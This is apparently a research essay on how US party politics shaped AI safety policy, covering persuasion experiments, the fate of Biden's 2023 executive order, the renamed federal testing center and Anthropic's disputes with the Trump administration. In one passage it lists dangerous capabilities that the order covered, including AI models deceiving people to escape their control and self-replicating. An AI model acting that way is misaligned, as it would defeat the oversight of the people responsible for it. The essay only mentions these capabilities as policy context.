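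### Messengers and arguments that might help

An unexpected messenger argues against the position people expect from their party. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested such messengers in *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change* (2018) by attributing corrections of false claims to different sources. Corrections attributed to Republicans, who had no obvious party reason to offer them, worked best. Afrouzi and Arteaga found similar results for leaders who surprised their own party on immigration.

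Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested the idea in a real advertising campaign. *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (2021) evaluated a month of online videos aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included Bob Inglis, the former congressman who had lost his primary in 2010. The campaign raised Republicans' understanding of climate change and its harms by several percentage points, according to surveys of 1,600 people.

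Moral reframing changes the argument instead of the speaker, by appealing to values the audience already holds. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading about pollution as contamination of something pure. Their *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) extended the method to other issues and to liberals, who became more willing to support military spending when the argument stressed fairness. These experiments measured opinions soon after people read one message, and no opponent replied to it, so the effects are probably larger than a campaign could achieve.

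Much larger experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic give reason for caution about famous supporters. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, the researchers told nearly 15,000 people about possible endorsements of one. Trump's endorsement divided respondents by party, and other endorsements often had no effect or a negative one.

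The next endorsement experiment, in April 2021, covered 7,249 unvaccinated people. Endorsements by Barack Obama and Biden reduced willingness to get vaccinated among Democrats as well as Republicans, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that unvaccinated Democrats may have had weak ties to their party, or may have distrusted a vaccine that needed famous people to promote it.

Baxter-King and colleagues had more success with plain facts about how contagious the virus was and how well vaccines worked, and with guidance from health authorities. Some of these messages had no effect, but those that worked moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, so they raised support without widening the partisan gap. The experiments measured stated intentions and attitudes, and the team did not preregister its analyses. Even so, the contrast gives AI safety advocates good reason to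 be wary of celebrity politicians, including ones from the party they hope to win over. A respected technical body could be a better source.

Unexpected messengers may also be better at changing how people see the parties than at changing their views on issues. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with an AI chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

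The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced the difference in people's warmth towards the two parties by 11 percent and the distance they perceived between the parties' positions by 19 percent. Talking to one from their own party that disagreed with them reduced these by 7 and 9 percent. Participants did not change their opinions on the issue, and they found these conversations less satisfying. Most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least four weeks later.

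A Republican who argues for AI safety testing could therefore weaken the belief that only Democrats want it, even if few people changed their minds about testing itself. That would still help, because agreeing would feel less socially risky. But because these effects are so brief, advocates would need messengers who kept speaking, rather than a single speech or advertisement.

### Experiments on AI itself

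No published experiment appears to have shown people the same catastrophic-risk policy while varying which party is said to support it. The closest studies vary what people hear about AI or link an AI product to a party.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement in which an invented politician, who had no party, was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

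The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs and did not push people further apart. Optimists responded more to bad news and pessimists to good news. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition on the subject. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a divisive issue.

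This is some evidence that political talk about AI need not polarize voters. It is weak evidence about parties, because the statements concerned jobs and the speaker gave nobody a reason to feel loyal or hostile. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared in a smaller follow-up survey about two months later.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closer to testing a partisan association. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed economics with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the other party. Another group read a stronger warning about the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph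 of him beside Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning, by 0.93 among those who saw the milder warning, and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive, and participants who saw it wrote more and argued more. The claim of bias accounted for most of the reduction in persuasion, and the added effect of the photograph and the details about Altman was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment tested trust in a product, though, and a person who distrusts ChatGPT because they think it is partisan may want more regulation of AI.

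Other studies show that the message itself affects opinion, so researchers must hold it constant when they vary the messenger. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment with 2,142 Americans, found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. If Republicans ignore a Democrat who warns of extinction, they may be reacting to the subject rather than the messenger's party.

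Several surveys that name politicians don't keep the rest of the question the same. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen, but the three statements differed in content. A poll by Demand Progress (2025) named Trump as a main sponsor of a bill to block state AI laws, then asked only Democrats whether their leaders should support it. No comparison group read about the same bill with a different sponsor, so we cannot tell how much Trump's name affected the answers.

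*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns (2024)* randomises the name of the party that uses AI deceptively. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered for August to November 2026, participants reflect on different parts of their identity before dividing $100 among organisations that address the effects of AI. Neither experiment tests the effect of which party sponsors AI regulation.

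### The missing experiment

A good experiment would describe a rule, such as mandatory safety tests for the most powerful AI models, in the same words to every participant and change only who is said to support it.

| Supporter in the description | What a comparison with the unnamed version would show |
|---|---|
| Nobody named | (baseline) |
| Democrats in Congress | Whether Democratic support repels Republicans |
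| Republicans in Congress | Whether Republican support attracts Republicans or repels Democrats |
| Members of both parties | Whether joint support protects the rule |
| A safety organisation funded mainly by Democratic donors | Whether an early advocate's ties matter when no politician is involved |

The last group is most relevant to the early entrants, but published experiments on party labels almost never include a similar group. Participants should then answer a question about a different AI safety measure with no sponsor. If Republicans who had read about the Democratic version also became less favourable to the second measure, the Democratic bill would have reduced their support for AI safety as a whole. If they opposed only the labelled bill, advocates could regain their support by finding a new sponsor.

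Researchers could also copy the citrus experiment. The federal institute that tests AI models began under Biden and continued under Trump with a new name, so researchers could truthfully attribute similar testing work to either president. This would show whether the president's name changes trust in the results. *Support for AI Development (2024)* gives a reason to try this. In its repeated polling, Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. The paper suggests that people may be more comfortable with powerful technology when their own party is in charge.

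The sample would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares supporting the rule. If a Democratic label lowered Republican support from 60 to 50 percent, about 385 Republicans per group would be enough. If it lowered support only to 55 percent, researchers would need about 1,530. With five versions and both parties, that makes roughly 15,300 participants, which may be one reason nobody seems to have done it. A second survey a month or more later would be worth the extra cost, given how quickly the effects faded in the studies by Battiston and Kim and colleagues.

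Researchers need to test legislators separately. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff have shown that this is possible by sending messages about AI policy to more than 7,000 American state legislators. They found that stories held the legislators' attention about as well as expert information. A similar experiment could vary the party ties of the organisation that sends the message and count how many Republican offices open it, reply or agree to a meeting.

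## The Biden executive order and the "woke AI" dispute

No published experiment has varied only the sponsor of an AI safety rule, but two presidents have signed orders on testing powerful AI models. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, then signed his own in June 2026. The two orders overlap only in part, so Trump may have objected to some of what Biden's order did, and not only to Biden's name on it. It therefore matters which provisions Trump rejected, which he kept and which he later brought back.

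### What Biden ordered

The catastrophic-risk part of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or deceiving people to escape their control.

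Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protect them from attack
- who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how the company secures them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour

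Until the department set its own thresholds, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Under the order, a company could still release a model after reporting alarming test results. For that reason, one AI safety advocate later argued that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly without further rules. Another replied that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to fix the problems behind them.

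Other provisions dealt with orders for DNA that could be used to make a pathogen, and with foreign customers who rent American cloud computers to train large models. The cloud provision built on an order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Biden's order assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write testing guidelines. It did not mention an AI Safety Institute, but the department announced one as part of NIST within days.

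In a section on workers, Biden directed the Labor Department to advise employers about job losses and the use of AI to monitor staff. A longer section, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", covered discrimination in sentencing, policing, hiring, housing and public benefits. Biden also made equity one of the order's eight principles and cited his earlier order on racial equity. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the results included guidance on agencies' own use of AI and a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

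The safety and equity provisions were mostly in separate sections, so a later president could have cancelled one set and kept the other. But they overlapped in the definition of red-teaming, which gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws that testers look for. Companies also had to report early tests of whether people could use their models to "influence real or virtual events", alongside tests on biological weapons and self-replication. These provisions did not tell companies what their chatbots should say about politics, but someone who already suspected the government of policing speech could have read them that way.

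### How "safety" came to mean content moderation

Among researchers, "AI safety" originally meant preventing an advanced system from pursuing goals hostile to humanity. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published in June 2024, describes how the term widened. Social researchers warned about biased algorithms in policing, lending and hiring. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies added "guardrails" to reduce hate speech and falsehoods from their chatbots. "Safety" could now mean preventing a chatbot from giving instructions for a bioweapon or from telling an offensive joke.

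In early 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Biden but not one admiring Trump. A bigger dispute followed in February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator drew Black founding fathers and non-white Nazi soldiers. Google had wanted to avoid showing only white people, but its correction went much too far. The company stopped Gemini from producing pictures of people while it worked on the problem.

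Many conservatives took such errors as proof that technology companies were building left-wing politics into AI. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, led an effort to redefine safety as the removal of these guardrails, arguing that AI "should not be taught to lie". Axios compared the term "safety" with "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but people define differently.

Republicans in Congress connected the complaints to the Biden administration, which they already accused of pressing social media companies to remove posts. In February 2024 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on federal grants for software that detects misinformation. A month later Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, wrote to Google's parent company about Gemini. In December the committee's Republican staff published a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, in which they accused the administration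 of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies to ask about their contacts with Biden's officials.

These inquiries were about speech, not weapons or cyberattacks. A Republican who attacked "AI safety" in 2024 may have been thinking of Gemini's pictures and may have had no opinion on red-team reports. The people who worried about catastrophe had not caused this dispute; the careless communicators, in Kahan's terms, were mostly software companies. But Biden's order made the confusion easier by putting weapons tests and racial equity under one title.

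### The repeal and the "woke AI" order

Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed it. The Washington Times (2024) reports that in the same sentence he promised to ban the use of AI to "censor the speech of American citizens". The Republican Party (2024) adopted the promise in its platform the following July, claiming that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party instead supported AI development rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform's passage on AI did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or safety tests.

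AI was not yet a top concern for voters, as Fortune (2024) noted that month. Party leaders were therefore taking sides before most voters had much reason to, as Carmines and Stimson would predict.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the whole order, along with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It told officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance, and to write an action plan within 180 days. It also called for AI systems free from ideological bias. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called the order a "placeholder" in Fortune (2025) and said agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies.

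The action plan appeared on July 23, 2025, the day Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. This order set two principles for the large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that they should be nonpartisan tools that do not favour dogmas, and the order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

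Unlike the "woke AI" order, the action plan addressed catastrophic risk. It recommended that the government evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Six months after repealing Biden's order, the administration was proposing its own version of his safety tests while attacking his equity goals.

### The institute's two renamings

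In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would have largely the same responsibilities under its new name. But the name Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced days later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), omitted the word "safety".

At an awards ceremony that week, Lutnick described the need for a place to ask "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and added that "we're not going to regulate it". In a harsher announcement, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reported. The center nevertheless kept evaluating the capabilities and risks of AI systems.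 MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Gastfriend's organisation, took this as a sign of bipartisan support for its core mission.

In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies and other organisations that launched under Biden with about 200 members. NIST explained the group's goals now included AI innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

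The institute's second renaming had a different cause. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

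The center continues its work but has little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility to his former employer, the AI company Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The halt was partial or temporary, since NIST lists a mid-June assessment of a Chinese model.

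The White House has since taken closer control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October on a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could give the center more influence over decisions, but it also ties the center's findings more closely to Trump. In the citrus experiment, Democrats trusted the same evidence less when Trump's name was attached to it. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to ask about the center's independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

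### Trump's own oversight order

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement alarmed officials who had favoured a hands-off policy, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026). On June 2, Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

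Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

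An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies had pushed for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Trump postponed the signing in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned him that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. After the signing, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

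Biden's order required developers to report their test results, while Trump's asks them to cooperate and covers only cyber capabilities. Trump's order goes further in one respect, because officials can test a model themselves instead of reading the company's results. But the institute had already signed voluntary access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Biden's definition of a dangerous model had included almost exactly what Mythos could do. Yet Trump's order opens by praising his administration for removing the constraints that "the prior administration" had placed on developers.

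### The provisions one by one

| Provision of the 2023 order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on large training runs, red-team results and computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025. The 2026 order offers voluntary access instead |
| NIST's testing work, carried out largely by the AI Safety Institute | Kept. The institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026 |
| Reports on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud computers | Revoked before the Commerce Department had finished the rule |
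| Screening of DNA orders as a condition of federal research funding | Revived. Trump ordered a revised version in May 2025, and his action plan supported screening |
| National security memorandum on AI | Biden issued it in October 2024, and Trump did not revoke it in January 2025 |
| Safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI | Replaced in April 2025 by guidance that kept extra checks for high-impact uses |
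| Guidance on job losses and AI in the workplace | Revoked. The 2025 action plan called for more study of AI's effects on jobs |
| Equity and civil-rights instructions | Revoked. The "woke AI" order treats diversity goals as a source of bias |

Revoking the order did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it. The health rule, for example, had its own legal basis, and existing civil-rights laws still apply to decisions made with AI.

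### Why Trump revoked it

Trump probably repealed the order so quickly and completely because it was Biden's. He promised to repeal it before it had produced much to object to, and he revoked all of it instead of only the parts he disliked. But the link to Biden was not enough to make him close the institute, and he kept another Biden order, on building AI data centres on federal land, for six months before replacing it with his own. Biden had also kept Trump's AI orders from 2019 and 2020, so a change of party does not end every AI policy.

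The equity goals gave Republicans their easiest argument. Without them, the party would have struggled to claim that a rule on reporting weapons tests imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". An order limited to catastrophic risk might have attracted less hostility in 2024. Dropping the equity goals is much less likely to have saved the mandatory reports. Trump could have revoked the equity section alone, and his 2026 order, which has no equity goals, did not restore mandatory reporting.

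Opposition to regulation best fits what happened to the reporting rule. In 2020 Trump's first administration told agencies to avoid needlessly hampering AI, so this objection cannot have been a reaction to the order Biden signed three years later. The platform also put its complaint about innovation first, in a chapter on the economy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute objected mainly to Biden's method. In R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the platform a backlash against making AI laws "by executive decree".

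The administration has imposed some AI rules of its own, however. Its "woke AI" order sets conditions on what models bought by the government may say. According to Transformer, the administration also used export controls to block Mythos and a related Anthropic model, and delayed an OpenAI model before approving it. Dislike of regulation also cannot explain why the administration removed the word "safety" from the name of a testing body with no power to regulate. The dispute over speech explains that better.

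The evidence suggests that Trump would have ended mandatory reporting whoever had introduced it, though perhaps not on his first day. We could be more confident that he objected to regulation itself if he had rejected a similar reporting rule from a Republican president, but no Republican president has proposed one.

### Did the order create lasting Republican opposition?

Some AI safety advocates argue that the movement took technical proposals to whoever was in power, and that Republicans turned against a fairly neutral subject once the Biden administration adopted some of those proposals. Others reply that Republicans were rejecting Biden and that their opposition to his policies is often weak. One advocate who met Republican congressional staff in 2025 did not find them hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. The staff were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position.

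Seven months after Biden signed the order, the parties had not yet formed opposing camps over AI in Congress. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) placed the main divide between people who trusted government to regulate AI and people who feared that rules would protect large companies from competition. Both groups included Democrats and Republicans. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, wanted to give existing agencies more resources instead of creating a new one for AI. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored a bill on AI accountability together.

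Later events also support the view that Republicans were mainly rejecting Biden. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws, and 11 months later Trump signed his own testing order, a version of a policy associated with Biden. But that change took almost a year and a half and came only after a new model frightened his officials, and developers still had no federal duty to report dangerous test results.

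Some advocates think the movement should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, which an executive order cannot have. Others thought at the time that Congress would not act soon, so an order was the best available option. The bill from Thune and Klobuchar gives some support to the second view. It had sponsors from both parties and a committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

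## The political ties of AI safety's early advocates

Republicans opposed Biden's order mostly because Biden issued it and because it regulated companies. But the people who had pushed for such rules also had political ties, through their donations, their previous jobs and the movement many of them belonged to. Opponents have brought up these ties since 2023. Did the ties turn anyone against AI safety who wasn't already opposed to it?

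### Left-leaning people and mostly Democratic money

Effective altruists lean heavily left. In the *EA Survey 2022*, which 3,567 people completed, 76.6 percent placed themselves on the left and 2.9 percent on the right. By 2024 the figures were 70 and 4.5 percent, with another 12 percent in the centre and 7 percent libertarian. The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the movement, and many live outside the United States or work on poverty or animal welfare instead of AI. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain 2024's left-to-right ratio of about 16 to 1.

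The movement's two best-known funders gave openly to Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, announced in 2016 that he would give $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats, and in 2020 he gave more than $20 million to a group supporting Biden. He said he made the 2016 donation because he saw Trump as a danger, and he did not mention AI.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $5 million to groups backing Biden in 2020. His publicly reported donations for the 2022 elections totalled about $40 million, nearly all for Democrats. The main political group he funded campaigned on preventing pandemics. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, he said he had given Republicans about as much through organisations that do not name their donors. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, had given Republicans more than $20 million and later pleaded guilty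 to making illegal contributions.

Bankman-Fried may therefore have given nearly as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but the public could see only the donations to Democrats. Secret donations can win access to politicians, but they don't change a cause's reputation with the other party's voters.

### Fellows in Congress and RAND's advice to Biden

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped start with nearly $3 million. A 1970 law allows such arrangements.

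Nobody disputes that the payments were made, but people disagree about their purpose. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows could help write laws affecting both companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity.

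The fellowships placed people with both parties. The article named fellows with two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also recruited Horizon fellows.

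RAND, a research organisation that has advised the government since the 1940s, had closer ties to Biden. Its head, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and his colleague Jeff Alstott had worked there with him. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for research on AI and biosecurity. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. Biden signed his AI order on October 30.

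This is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, although the head of a think tank has reasons to exaggerate its influence to his staff. It is not evidence that Open Philanthropy decided the order's contents. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Alstott had also sent a proposal for licensing AI developers to about 40 congressional staff members "of both parties" and asked them to keep it off the public internet, a request that made the work look worse than its contents did.

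### How the complaint moved to the right

Most of the critics Politico quoted in 2023 were not conservatives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and David Skaggs was a former Democratic congressman. Venkatasubramanian and the AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias. Raji also thought licensing would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors.

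Conservative outlets soon retold the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing" organisation, where Politico had written only of Silicon Valley billionaires. The New American repeated Raji's argument about monopolies. The conservative versions kept the complaint, first made by people on the left, that safety advocates were helping big companies.

Republican leaders did not need that story to oppose Biden's order. Their 2024 platform attacked the order without mentioning effective altruism, RAND or Open Philanthropy.

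### David Sacks against Anthropic

Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism than any other large AI company. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny joined the trust that helps choose the company's directors in September 2023, though he left within months. After Biden's term, Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Chhabra was Anthropic's head of national security when he gave the Senate the statement *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

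On October 13, 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that advanced AI was "a real and mysterious creature", unlike an ordinary machine. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, attacked the company the next day, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an effort to get the government to write rules in its favour. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

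The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, defended the company, which would not have made it look less partisan. A week after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, listed the company's government contracts, and said it had hired both Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. He said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's tax bill, the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and noted that senators of both parties had rejected it.

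Sacks's accusation was partly true, since Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. But the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it seems unlikely to have damaged many startups. In 2023 Clark had also opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Raji thought licensing was the rule that would help large companies most. Anthropic may still have acted partly out of self-interest, because a company that has already paid for safety work gains something when its competitors have to pay for it too.

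The October dispute was about regulation, and what Sacks said on the first day could equally have been said of a Republican company. But the dispute quickly became political. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI". Amodei responded by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most of its competitors.

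### The break with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the military was far more damaging. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, knew the company's views when his department gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Military users had accepted Anthropic's restrictions on its Claude models since 2024. That autumn the department, which Trump had renamed the Department of War in September, demanded that Claude be available "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin described what happened next in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

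Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. It still would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about citizens. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. These threats are difficult to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

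Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Days later the department formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

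| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Kind of risk the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
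| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from military supply chain upheld, 2 to 1 |

The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech had provoked the government. Lin relied partly on the department's complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court's majority found no connection between the government's action and the company's advocacy of AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Neither court said the government had acted because of the company's Democratic employees or donors.

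The judges did not divide neatly by party either. Biden had appointed Lin, and Trump had appointed the two judges in the appeals court's majority. But George H. W. Bush had appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that she thought the second law also required malicious intent. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18.

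The Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, according to MeriTalk. In November the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. The next day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him objecting to terms that barred weapons development and battlefield management. In Lin's account, Anthropic had insisted on only the two narrower limits.

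### Military use or catastrophic risk?

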